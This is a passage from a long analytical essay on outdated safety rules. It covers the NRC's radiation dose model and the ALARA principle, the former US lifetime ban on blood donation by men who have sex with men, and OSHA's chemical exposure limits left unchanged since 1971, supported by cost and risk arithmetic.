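In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine concluded that LNT was not a sound way to estimate risk at low doses. The same year, a committee of the US National Academies considered much the same studies and concluded that LNT was the most reasonable description of the evidence. The ICRP itself says that studies of exposed people give LNT "considerable, although not decisive, support".

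A threshold might also make less practical difference than either side expects. The NRC's 2026 proposal cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers. A threshold at that level would weaken the case for cutting the last fraction of a millisievert from public doses, but it wouldn't show that the worker limit is too strict.

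### What a dose avoided is worth

ALARA requires comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The NRC's guidance values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. The NRC calculates this figure by multiplying the value people place on small reductions in their risk of death by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. If that cancer risk is 5 per cent per sievert, the figure equals about $10.4 million for each computed death avoided.

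Suppose a new shield would spare each of 20 workers 1 mSv a year for five years. The total dose avoided would be 100 person-millisieverts, or 10 person-rem, which the NRC values at $52,000. A plant should buy the shield if it costs $40,000 but not if it costs $80,000.

The agency says that plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a dose, and that their own benchmarks are generally well above $5,200. When the NRC rejected the hormesis petitions in 2021, it said that ALARA doesn't require a licensee to reach the lowest possible dose or to use every available method. The agency still considers that a correct description of the law, but it now argues that licensees and inspectors have come to expect any available reduction, whatever it costs. If so, the duty became stricter without anyone amending it, much like a zero-tolerance limit.

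Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that ALARA can cancel out any saving the industry makes, because a plant that becomes cheaper to run can afford more protection, which then counts as "reasonable". This would be a serious defect if regulators judged protection by what a plant can afford, but the NRC's $5,200 does not rise when a plant becomes more profitable.

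ALARA's share of the cost of nuclear power is hard to isolate, because the same concrete wall may reduce routine doses, keep the plant within its legal limits and contain an accident. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the whole 2026 proposal, of which removing ALARA is only a part, would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. US nuclear plants produce nearly 800 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Even if all of the savings went to those plants, they would amount to about one cent per megawatt-hour, and a megawatt-hour sells for tens of dollars.

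That estimate may be too low, because the NRC did not quantify every effect and the walls at existing plants have already been paid for. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at large existing reactors but thinks that companies designing smaller ones could move faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with claims that ALARA is a leading reason nuclear power is expensive.

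### Fukushima

The response to the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant is the most costly example of people acting to avoid low doses. The government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres, and in April it added places farther away where residents could expect more than 20 mSv in the first year. That was the strictest level in the range of 20 to 100 mSv that the ICRP recommends for emergency planning. For the clean-up, the government adopted a long-term goal of 1 mSv a year above the natural background.

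Roughly 150,000 people left their homes. Local authorities in Fukushima prefecture have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people there. Frail people suffered most. After the accident, residents of five evacuated nursing homes died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate (Nomura et al., 2013).

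The United Nations committee estimated that evacuation spared adults from the nearest towns up to about 50 mSv in the first year. If all 150,000 people had avoided that much, the total would be 7,500 person-sieverts, which under LNT means 375 cancer deaths avoided over several decades. Most people avoided much less, so 375 is a rough upper bound on the deaths prevented by avoiding first-year doses, though the ICRP warns against figures of this kind. People from the worst-contaminated towns would also have received substantial doses in later years if they had stayed.

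The 2,300 deaths include people whose homes the tsunami had destroyed, so not all of them resulted from radiation policy. But if even one in six came from moving people away from radiation, the evacuation killed as many people as it could have saved under that generous assumption. The evacuation deaths also came years before the cancers would have.

Officials did not know in March 2011 how much radiation would escape from the Fukushima plant, and they had good reason to fear a much larger release than the one that occurred. The decision to evacuate early is therefore easier to defend than how officials carried it out, which in some cases left hospital patients on buses for hours without medical care. Keeping people away for years is harder to defend, because by then the authorities had measured the doses.

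The clean-up goal can be tested against the NRC's price for a dose avoided. In 2016 Japan's economy ministry put the cost of decontamination at 4 trillion yen, then about $36 billion. At $520,000 per person-sievert, the clean-up would have to avoid about 70,000 person-sieverts to justify that cost, equivalent to sparing a million people 70 mSv each. The whole prefecture had about two million inhabitants, and most of them stood to receive only a few millisieverts. The clean-up is therefore hard to justify on cancer risk alone, though it also gave people back their farms and towns, which the calculation leaves out.

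The government described 1 mSv as a long-term goal. Many residents understandably took it as the line between safe and dangerous, since it is also the usual legal limit for the public. ALARA would have called for weighing each further reduction against the burden it placed on the people it was meant to protect. A fixed number replaced that weighing, and it was easier to explain and to demand.

### Executive Order 14300 and the NRC's proposal

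Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order complained that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Its example was that plants must protect people against doses smaller than those they get from nature. If LNT is right, that requirement is rational, because a dose from a plant adds to the risk from the natural dose. The order told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" in their place.

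The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and some run by its contractors, acted first. The law firm Pillsbury says the department removed ALARA in January 2026 and adopted no direct replacement. Zhang dates the change to 2025 and adds that the department made it without a public rulemaking.

The NRC announced its own proposal on July 1, 2026. The agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, and concluded that the evidence did not support a simple rule that any dose below a fixed number is safe. It also found no alternative to the linear no-threshold (LNT) model that was ready for regulatory use. In its draft, the agency calls LNT the most appropriate model available, but says it will rely on "selected aspects" of the model and put less emphasis on the absence of a threshold.

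| | Current rules | The NRC's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker limit | 50 mSv a year, with an exception for planned special exposures | Same limit, with a further way to exceed it in a single year |
| Public limit | 1 mSv a year | Same limit, with higher ones allowed case by case |
| Model | LNT | Linear model kept |
| Duty below the limits | ALARA | Set actions at set doses, the "graded approach" |
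| Constraint on emissions to the air | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year |

The graded approach keeps the existing requirements that a licensee train workers it expects to receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those it expects to receive more than 5 mSv. The NRC plans to issue guidance that would let a licensee refuse any further precaution costing more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. The licensee could skip the analysis when projected doses to the public are below 0.25 mSv a year.

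The NRC says ALARA left too much room for judgment, and it wants to replace this standard with a series of rules. In the other cases, officials had too little room for judgment because they were bound by a fixed number. The NRC says that under ALARA companies could not tell when they had done enough, and that inspectors might enforce the duty selectively. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that ALARA had made regulation a "moving target".

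The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body, similarly complains that a process meant to balance costs and benefits has often become simply minimising dose. ANS's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, had gone further the year before, recommending both an end to ALARA and higher dose limits for workers and the public.

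The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and longtime critic of the nuclear industry's safety record, sees no technical or practical basis for changing how the NRC uses LNT or ALARA. Chanese Forté, one of its scientists, accused the government of following the wishes of the White House and of companies that would profit. Her colleague Edwin Lyman pointed out that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in certain cases, even though the caps stay the same. The NRC (2026) has publicised the unchanged limits, and Nieh said the agency was not "lowering the standard for safety". Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also describes a new route to higher doses for some workers, who could exceed the limit in one year if their total over several years stayed within bounds.

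Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replies that companies will keep trying to reduce doses and will not let them rise to the limits. He may well be right about existing plants, which the NRC says could keep their current programmes under the new rules. But companies that carry on as before will save little money, because the proposal can bring large savings only where someone does less than ALARA would have required.

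The NRC wants to keep its risk model but drop the duty to reduce doses below the limits, treating the limits as sufficient on their own. Under that model, a worker who receives the annual limit of 50 mSv takes on a one-in-400 chance of dying from cancer as a result. Injuries at work kill about one American worker in 28,000 each year. The NRC justified its limit in 1991 by saying that radiation workers would face about the same risk of death as workers in other industries. That comparison goes back to the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, which assumed that average doses would be about a tenth of the limit or less. ALARA was meant to keep them there. If companies stop trying to reduce doses, the limit permits far more risk than the comparison suggested.

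The proposal has partial answers to this. Cheap precautions would still pass the cost test, and plants have invested heavily in equipment and habits that keep doses low. But the NRC's guidance describes the test as one acceptable method, while ALARA is a duty in the regulations themselves. A regulator who accepts LNT and wants more certainty could keep the duty and write the $5,200 figure into it. The NRC considered issuing a clarification but decided against it because it did not expect a lasting change in practice.

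The executive order required final rules within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. The NRC published its proposal on July 15, after several postponements, and took comments until August 31. As of September 1, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 17, 2027, as the expected date of the final rule. The November deadline passed without a final rule, and ALARA was still in the NRC's regulations in early December.

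### The parts that really are out of date

While the argument over LNT went on, other parts of the American rules became outdated. The general regulations use dose calculation methods that the ICRP recommended in 1977, and the requirements for radioactive releases from reactors use methods from 1959. In 2008 NRC staff recommended bringing the rules into line with the ICRP's latest advice. After the agency published an early outline in 2014, it received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the changes because the writers doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The agency abandoned the effort in 2016, saying that the existing rules still protected people adequately. The 2026 proposal would allow but not require licensees to use newer methods.

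Some of the newer advice supports stricter limits. In 1990 the ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, but the NRC kept its limit of 50 mSv a year. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners turned down a staff recommendation to begin work on a lower limit. Evidence has also grown that smaller doses than scientists once thought can cloud the lens of the eye. In 2016 an American advisory council recommended lowering the yearly limit for the lens from 150 mSv to 50 mSv. In its proposal, the NRC calls those findings preliminary and leaves the limit at 150 mSv.

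## The lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men

In the early 1980s regulators had good reason to stop men who have sex with men from giving blood. AIDS was spreading fast among them, there was no test for it, and transfusions could pass it on. The FDA's *Revised Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2015) puts the risk before testing at about one in 2,500 units of blood. People with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, were in particular danger because manufacturers made their clotting medicine from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, and one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Thousands of recipients caught HIV before scientists had identified it.

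In 1983 the FDA began recommending that blood centres tell donors about the risk factors for AIDS and turn away people who had them. This policy prevented many infections, and nothing else could make transfusions safer at the time. In September 1985 the agency settled on a stricter rule, under which blood centres were to refuse for life any man who had had sex with another man, "even one time, since 1977". Blood services call any such exclusion a deferral, whether it lasts a few months or a lifetime.

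Blood centres started testing donations for HIV antibodies in March 1985, shortly before the strict rule was introduced, according to the National Academies' *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995). This kind of test later undermined the rule, but the rule was sensible in 1985 because the early test missed recent infections and regulators had little experience with it.

The ban assumed that HIV was far more common among men who have sex with men than among other donors, and that blood centres could not reliably tell which of these men had it. The first assumption is still true, as they account for more than 70 per cent of new HIV diagnoses in the United States. The second became false, and this is easy to demonstrate, unlike in the dispute over low doses of radiation.

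### What a test can miss

The body needs time to make antibodies to HIV, so an antibody test misses a donor who caught the virus last week. Nucleic acid tests, which American blood centres have used since 1999, can detect the virus sooner because they look for its genetic material. According to AABB, an association of transfusion specialists and blood banks, these tests shortened the window period (the days after infection before a test can detect the virus) by 11 to 15 days compared with antibody tests. Laboratories usually test samples from 6 to 16 donors together to save money, which leaves a window of about 9 days.

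If a donor caught HIV before the window began, the test finds it and the blood centre discards the blood. Most of the remaining risk comes from people who give blood during the window:

$$\text{residual risk}=\text{rate of new infection}\times\text{window period}.$$

If 2 in 100,000 donors catch HIV each year and the test misses infections for the first 9 days, the risk of an undetected infection is 0.00002 × 9/365, or about one in 2 million donations. The table compares this with a group in which 500 in 100,000 people catch HIV each year, and with an antibody test that misses infections for 13 days longer.

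| New infections per 100,000 donors a year | Risk per donation, 22-day window | Risk per donation, 9-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 500 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8,000 |

Even with the better test, a donor from the second group is 250 times as likely to pass on HIV, which is a good reason to ask donors about recent risks. In 2015 the FDA estimated that dropping all such questions and relying on tests alone could roughly quadruple the number of transfusions that transmit HIV.

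But the formula counts only new infections. A man who caught HIV in 1985 and came to give blood in 2005 would have had detectable antibodies for nearly twenty years. The arithmetic supports turning people away for a few weeks after a risky encounter, or for a few months to allow for faulty memory and late test results, but not over an encounter decades earlier.

Old infections could still matter if laboratories made mistakes, such as releasing a unit that had failed its test. This would happen more often if more people with HIV gave blood. The FDA investigated and concluded that computerised stock control had made such errors a minimal source of risk.

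The ban was also inconsistent with the agency's other rules. Before 2015, a woman who had sex with a man she knew to be HIV-positive could give blood a year later, while a man who had sex with another man once in 1978 was barred for life. Yet in a study covering about half the American blood supply, sex with an HIV-positive partner raised a donor's odds of having HIV 132-fold, compared with 62-fold for sex between men.

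### The vote to keep a "suboptimal" rule

By 2010 the American Red Cross and other blood collectors supported a shorter deferral (The Washington Times, 2010). That June, a federal advisory committee on blood safety voted 9 to 6 against changing the ban, though Metro Weekly (2010) noted that members seemed to disagree about what a vote for change would mean. A few hours later the committee voted 14 to 0 that the ban was "suboptimal" because it let in some high-risk donors and kept out some low-risk ones (National Hemophilia Foundation, *HHS Releases Next Steps on MSM Blood Donation Issue*, 2011). The committee recommended keeping the ban until research supported a safe alternative.

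The two votes are less contradictory than they look, because the committee knew how safe the blood supply was under the ban and nobody had tried another policy in the United States. According to California Healthline's *Panel Votes Against Altering FDA Policy on Blood Donation*, the panel thought a change would add a small but unacceptable risk.

But this set a very hard test for any alternative. If the risk doubled from one in 2 million, it would add only ten infected units in 20 million donations. The government considered a pilot study of a new policy but dropped the idea because of statistical, financial and logistical difficulties. It had to rely on indirect research at home and on the experience of countries that had already changed their rules.

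Officials also had more to fear from relaxing the ban too soon than from keeping it too long. If they relaxed it and a patient caught HIV, the victim would be identifiable, and investigators could trace the infection to a donor and a decision. Keeping the ban meant collecting less blood, but no patient could show that a missing unit would have helped her.

Blood authorities had seen people punished for failing to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, recall that slow action against HIV led to thousands of preventable infections, and that inquiries in France, Japan and Britain blamed policymakers and blood services. A French court sent the former head of the national transfusion centre to prison. Officials faced no comparable punishment for turning away too many healthy donors.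 The ban lasted three decades even though it stood only in FDA guidance, which the agency could revise without Congress.

### The recipients' case

Many recipients wanted the ban to stay. In 2010, the National Hemophilia Foundation's medical advisory council opposed any change. Its *Resolution on blood donor deferral policy* cites government figures showing that men who have sex with men were catching HIV at 44 times the rate of other men. It also warns of "other, unforeseen infections" and appeals to the precautionary principle. A coalition of patient groups addressed the federal committee that June, according to the foundation's *Federal blood safety committee reviews donor deferral rules*. The coalition included the Committee of Ten Thousand, founded by people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from their medicine.

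Their case rests partly on the recipient's strong claim to set the safety margin, since she bears the whole risk of infection and gains little when more people can give blood. The models that Mosselmans and colleagues reviewed support the claim that she gains little, because replacing a lifetime ban with a one-year deferral added only about 1 per cent more donors. The delay in replacing the ban therefore lost little blood. It mainly harmed the men who were excluded, who told researchers that the policy was discriminatory and stigmatising.

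The warning about unforeseen infections is also serious. HIV once had no test, and in 2022 mpox spread around the world, partly through sex. But asking donors about recent partners gives most of the same protection. A lifetime ban adds protection only against an infection that people can carry unnoticed for years and that no test can detect.

The figure of 44 is less persuasive because the men who gave blood were not typical of the whole group. Researchers found HIV in 0.25 per cent of men who gave blood despite the ban and admitted having had sex with men. The rate among men who regularly have sex with men was 11 to 12 per cent. Most of those who knew or suspected that they had HIV had evidently not given blood.

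### One year in 2015, three months in 2020

The best evidence for change came from Australia, which had replaced its lifetime ban with a one-year deferral. Researchers compared the five years before the change with the five years after. Tests found HIV in 24 of 4,025,571 donations before and 24 of 4,964,628 after. With counts this small, the true rate could have halved or risen by about 40 per cent, so the comparison rules out a large increase but not a modest one. Australian donors, unlike American donors, also sign a declaration that warns of fines and prison for lying.

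Meanwhile, compliance with the American ban was falling. Men who had had sex with men made up an estimated 0.6 per cent of male donors in 1993 and 2.6 per cent in 2013, though researchers measured the two years differently. Interviews suggested that donors tended to answer the questionnaire according to whether they thought their blood was safe, so a man who was sure his was could answer "no" about sex with men without feeling dishonest. Donors are less likely to follow a rule they consider baseless, so it also protects recipients less.

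In November 2014 a federal advisory committee voted 16 to 2 for a one-year deferral, and the FDA adopted it in December 2015. The revision came five and a half years after the ban's premise failed if we date that failure to 2010, when the committee called the ban suboptimal, or sixteen years after if we date it to 1999, when nucleic acid testing began. Advisers conceded the point in 2010, but the arithmetic had been available for much longer.

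In 2015 the FDA decided against asking each donor about his own behaviour instead, because nobody had validated a questionnaire. It also doubted that donors could know whether their partners were faithful, since by one estimate about a quarter of supposedly monogamous couples experience infidelity. A man who had been with one husband for twenty years could now give blood only if the two had not had sex for a year.

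The next change came much faster, in April 2020, when the FDA cut the deferral to three months. The president had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 a month earlier. The FDA's *Revised Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2020) took effect without the usual public comment beforehand because the country was short of blood. The agency had evidence for the shorter deferral, since American monitoring had found no added risk in the two years after the 2015 change, and Britain and Canada had already moved to three months. But the shortage also made lost donations visible, which they had not been in 2010.

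### The same questions for every donor

Britain dropped its separate rule for men who have sex with men in 2021, after a review called FAIR (For the Assessment of Individualised Risk). The reviewers combined surveillance of infections with research on how people catch HIV to find behaviour that predicts a recent infection in anyone. The strongest predictors were having new or multiple partners and, among people who did, having anal sex. Under the FAIR rules, blood services turn away anyone who has had anal sex with a new partner or several partners in the past three months. They also ask about recent gonorrhoea and drug use during sex.

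*Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* (Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly counts that let us compare the three and a half years on either side of the change.

| England | January 2018 to June 2021 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 5.38 million | 5.28 million |
| Donors with HIV | 25 | 26 |
| Donors with HIV who were men who have sex with men | 5 | 10 |
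| Donors with syphilis who were men who have sex with men | 68 | 170 |
| Other donors with syphilis | 200 | 308 |

The total number of donors with HIV hardly changed. The rise from 5 to 10 among men who have sex with men is too small to distinguish from chance, and some increase is expected when more of these men can give blood. The tests also caught these infections. Syphilis is more worrying because a recent case suggests that the donor has had the kind of sexual contact that also spreads HIV. Syphilis itself is not a major danger to British recipients, since laboratories test every donation for it. Its rise across England explains part of the increase among donors, but probably not all of it.

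Canada followed in 2022, replacing its three-month deferral with individual questions. America's Blood Centers (2023) reported that Canada's ENGAGE study had found injecting drugs, having more than two anal sex partners and having new ones to be strong predictors of HIV. A Canadian model estimated that the change would increase risk by 300 per cent, or one more infected unit in every 25 million donations. Mosselmans and colleagues remark that a cautious blood bank may find the first figure intolerable while society as a whole accepts the second. They also report that six earlier models of shorter deferrals all predicted more HIV-positive male donors than Australia, Canada and Britain went on to find.

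*HIV Risk Behavior Profiles Among Men Who Have Sex with Men* (Custer, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023) describes ADVANCE, an American study partly funded by the FDA. Researchers recruited 1,566 men aged 18 to 39 in eight metropolitan areas who had recently had sex with a man and were interested in giving blood. The men answered questions about their behaviour and gave a blood sample. Four had HIV, and none of the four had caught it recently.

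About half the men without HIV were taking PrEP, a medicine that prevents infection. Of the 789 who were not, 66 per cent had at most one partner or no anal sex in the previous three months. After applying all the proposed questions, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the participants could give blood.

ADVANCE showed that simple questions can separate men who report low-risk behaviour from those who report high-risk behaviour. The sample included no recent infections, so the study could not show that the questions identify donors in the window period. Custer and colleagues also say it was too small to compare the new policy with the old one. The evidence that individual questions were safe came mainly from Britain and Canada, where the authorities had reported no safety problems.

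In May 2023 the FDA recommended the same questions for everyone. The FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023) sets them out in order:

1. Blood centres ask every donor about new partners, and about having more than one partner, in the past three months.
2. If the answer to either is yes, they ask about anal sex in the same period.
3. If that answer is also yes, they turn the donor away for now.

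Three months is about ten times the window period for HIV and also covers the window periods for hepatitis B and C, according to AABB's *How individual donor assessment was informed by research* (2023).

The FDA became stricter about PrEP. The medicine can keep the virus at levels too low for a test to detect, so a person who catches HIV despite taking it may test negative for much longer than 9 days. Donors must therefore wait three months after their last pill or two years after their last injection. This excludes many men who are careful about their health, and the agency tells them not to stop their medicine to give blood. The rule also depends on donors answering honestly. Debrah and colleagues tested stored samples from 84 male donors in England who had syphilis in 2023 and found PrEP drugs in six, although the British rules exclude people who take it.

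### Results and rules as of 2026

American monitoring shows that the risk continued to fall. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis of about 60 per cent of the blood supply from 2017 to 2023. New HIV infections fell from 2.22 per 100,000 donors a year under the one-year deferral to 1.03 under the three-month deferral. The estimated residual risk fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations. The formula with a 9-day window gives similar figures of 0.55 and 0.25.

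The shorter deferral probably did not cause this improvement, since better treatment and PrEP were reducing HIV more widely. But the figures show no large increase. They end in 2023, the year blood centres began to adopt the individual questions, so they provide little evidence about that change. England's counts through 2024 are better evidence.

In June 2026, the FDA's *Blood Guidances* list still included the 2023 recommendations and showed no later guidance on HIV and donors. New Zealand has also moved from a three-month deferral to individual assessment (Saxton, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy*). Iceland's gender-neutral rules took effect on September 1 (Lavers, 2026, *Iceland implements gender-neutral blood donor rules*).

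Blood banks are now adjusting to new medicines faster than they once adjusted to new tests. In 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, a form of PrEP injected every six months. By July, AABB had added it to the list of medicines that donors must declare, with a two-year wait after the last dose.

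## Workplace chemical limits unchanged since 1971

Unlike the rules on food dyes and blood donors, which stayed too strict for too long, most American limits on chemicals in workplace air are too lenient. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted them in 1971 and has not changed them since, though researchers have found harm at lower concentrations. On its website, OSHA calls many of them "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". The limits now fail to cover some harmful exposures, as a training-compute threshold would fail to cover some dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less compute.

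### A starting list that became permanent

A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may let workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without hearings or public comment. OSHA took about 400 limits from the Labor Department's rules for government contractors. The department had taken those from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. About 25 more came from a private standards body.

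The limits are based on research from the 1950s and 1960s, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). They deal mostly with acute effects, which appear soon after exposure, and leave out newer research on diseases that develop over years at lower concentrations.

Congress considered the list good enough to start with and expected OSHA to replace its numbers as knowledge grew. A Senate committee warned that the first standards "may not be as effective or up to date as is desirable", and thought it essential that OSHA keep improving them. ACGIH still reviews its own list every year, but OSHA has rarely updated its numbers to match. The table compares limits for three solvents, in parts per million.

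| Substance | OSHA's legal limit | Limit OSHA set in 1989, since struck down | ACGIH's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichloroethylene (TCE), for degreasing metal | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Perchloroethylene, for dry cleaning | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Carbon disulfide, for making rayon | 20 | 4 | 1 |

ACGIH considers only health, and it does not think its figures should become law until someone has also considered cost and technology. A gap between the columns therefore shows that specialists no longer believe the 1971 numbers protect workers, but it doesn't prove that OSHA should adopt the lower number.

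### The benzene decision

OSHA's difficulty in changing the limits goes back to a dispute over benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many industrial chemicals. The 1971 limit was 10 parts per million, which health experts had chosen to prevent blood disorders other than cancer. By 1977 several studies had shown that high exposures cause leukaemia.

Under its standing policy for carcinogens, OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and set the limit as low as the affected industries could achieve without ruin. For benzene, this gave a limit of 1 part per million. The agency did not estimate how many workers were dying at 10 parts per million, because under its policy the estimate would not have changed the limit. This is close to the reasoning behind the Delaney clause, except that OSHA allowed for what industry could not achieve.

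The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) wrote that the law requires safe workplaces but not risk-free ones. Before OSHA changes a limit, it must show that workers probably face a "significant" risk under the existing one, and that the change would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has since used a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year career as its benchmark. Only three other justices joined his opinion, though lower courts have treated it as binding.

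Stevens worried that the carcinogen policy would let OSHA impose the strictest achievable limit on each of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens in American workplaces, without showing that the limit would save anyone. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that scientists often cannot measure a real risk. He wrote that the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

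The evidence on benzene gave each of them some support. An industry witness had calculated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years that is at most 15 deaths, or a risk of one in 2,000 for each worker, half the risk in Stevens's example. But most of these workers breathed far less benzene than the legal limit of 10 parts per million. In one survey of 496 petrochemical workers, only 7 breathed more than 5 parts per million. OSHA later estimated that breathing the full 10 parts per million for a whole career would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. It adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, ten years after its first attempt.

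The case also depended on who had the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress sometimes requires the opponents of a rule to prove that a substance is safe, but had not done so here. Under the food additive law, a new product stays off the market if its safety is in doubt. OSHA, however, must prove that a workplace substance is dangerous, so the 1971 limit stays in place when the evidence is uncertain.

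### 428 limits in one rule

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 rules on individual substances. It concluded that at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use and would never catch up with new ones, so it decided to update its list of chemical limits all at once.

The agency started with substances for which ACGIH now recommended a stricter limit than OSHA's, or for which OSHA had no limit. For each, it asked whether studies had found harm at concentrations the law still allowed. If they had, it set a new limit, often with a safety margin below the lowest level known to cause harm. The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left nearly all the rest unchanged. About nine in ten of the final limits matched ACGIH's.

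OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year and cost employers $788 million a year, or about $1.2 million per death prevented. Even doubled to allow for inflation up to 2014, that figure is far below the $10.4 million per death implied by the NRC's price for avoiding radiation. OSHA may have overestimated the number of deaths prevented, but the rule would have passed the NRC's test even if the estimate was several times too high.

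Companies sued over limits they thought were too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued over limits it thought were too weak. Together they challenged 23 specific limits and OSHA's general approach. Peg Seminario, the AFL-CIO's director of safety and health, complained to Multinational Monitor (1992) that OSHA had "treated all chemicals the same".

In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428 limits. The judges allowed OSHA to cover many substances in one rule but required separate evidence for each limit. For every substance, the agency had to estimate the risk at existing exposures and justify the new limit. It also had to show that each affected industry had the technology to comply and could afford to do so.

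The judges found mistakes in OSHA's work. OSHA seemed to have based its limit for bismuth telluride on a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the limit. For two carcinogens, OSHA lacked time for a fuller analysis and chose limits it admitted were too weak. At the new limit for one of them, vinyl bromide, it expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a career.

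The industry and the union may both have been right about the flaws in OSHA's new limit for perchloroethylene, yet workers ended up worse off. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford the limit of 25 parts per million, OSHA compared their costs with the revenue and profits of all personal services, including funeral homes and barber shops. The industry said this understated the burden more than tenfold. The union cited a risk assessment that predicted 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at 10 parts per million. The court could not tell from OSHA's explanation who was right, so it rejected the limit, and the legal maximum went back to 100 parts per million. If the risk is proportional to exposure, a career at that concentration would cause about 64 extra deaths per 1,000 workers.

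The judges acknowledged that OSHA's shortcut might have been "the only practical way" to make a badly needed revision. They told the agency to ask Congress for a different law, as the D.C. Circuit had done in its ruling on dyes five years earlier. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. OSHA went back to the 1971 limits, which protected workers less than the rule the unions had challenged as too weak.

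Nobody had ever tested the 1971 limits this way. OSHA had adopted them without a hearing, a risk estimate or a study of what industry could afford, and most came from an earlier edition of the private list it relied on in 1989. The old limits would have done worse than the new ones under the court's test. But a court reviews the rule an agency has just made, and when it strikes that rule down, the previous one returns by default. Demanding strong evidence for each change therefore protects the existing limit, whether it is too weak or too strict. The 1989 rule had lowered 212 limits and raised one, as OSHA (1993) noted after the ruling, and the court cancelled the increase too.

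The demand for evidence still has a purpose, because without it OSHA could have imposed heavy costs on dry cleaners based on a comparison with undertakers. But while the court considered the danger of adopting a badly supported limit, it had no way to account for the danger of keeping an old one that was also badly supported.

### One chemical at a time

OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much shorter list of 60 substances, which it cut to 20 and then to 7. It spent several years studying the risks, factories and costs. At a meeting in 1996 almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. The agency issued no new limits. It found that exposures to some of the seven, including carbon disulfide, had already fallen, and that others would take too much work to analyse.

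Early in his term as head of OSHA, which ran from 2009 to 2017, David Michaels said the agency had issued two chemical standards in the previous twelve years, one of them only because of a court order, according to the trade magazine ISHN. According to OSHA's website, 16 substances have received new limits through the full procedure since 1970. The agency has limits for about 470 substances, so at that pace it would need more than a thousand years to set new limits for all of them.

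Two of the most important changes took about four decades each. Silica dust, which workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete, scars the lungs and causes cancer. In 1974 the government's workplace health researchers recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and OSHA said it was considering a new rule. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016 and estimated that it would save more than 600 lives a year. Beryllium, a light metal used in aerospace and weapons, can cause an incurable lung disease. OSHA proposed halving its limit in 1975 and cut it by 90% in 2017, which it expected to save about 90 lives a year. Both efforts began before the benzene decision and had stalled well before the 1992 ruling, so the courts were not the only cause of the delays.

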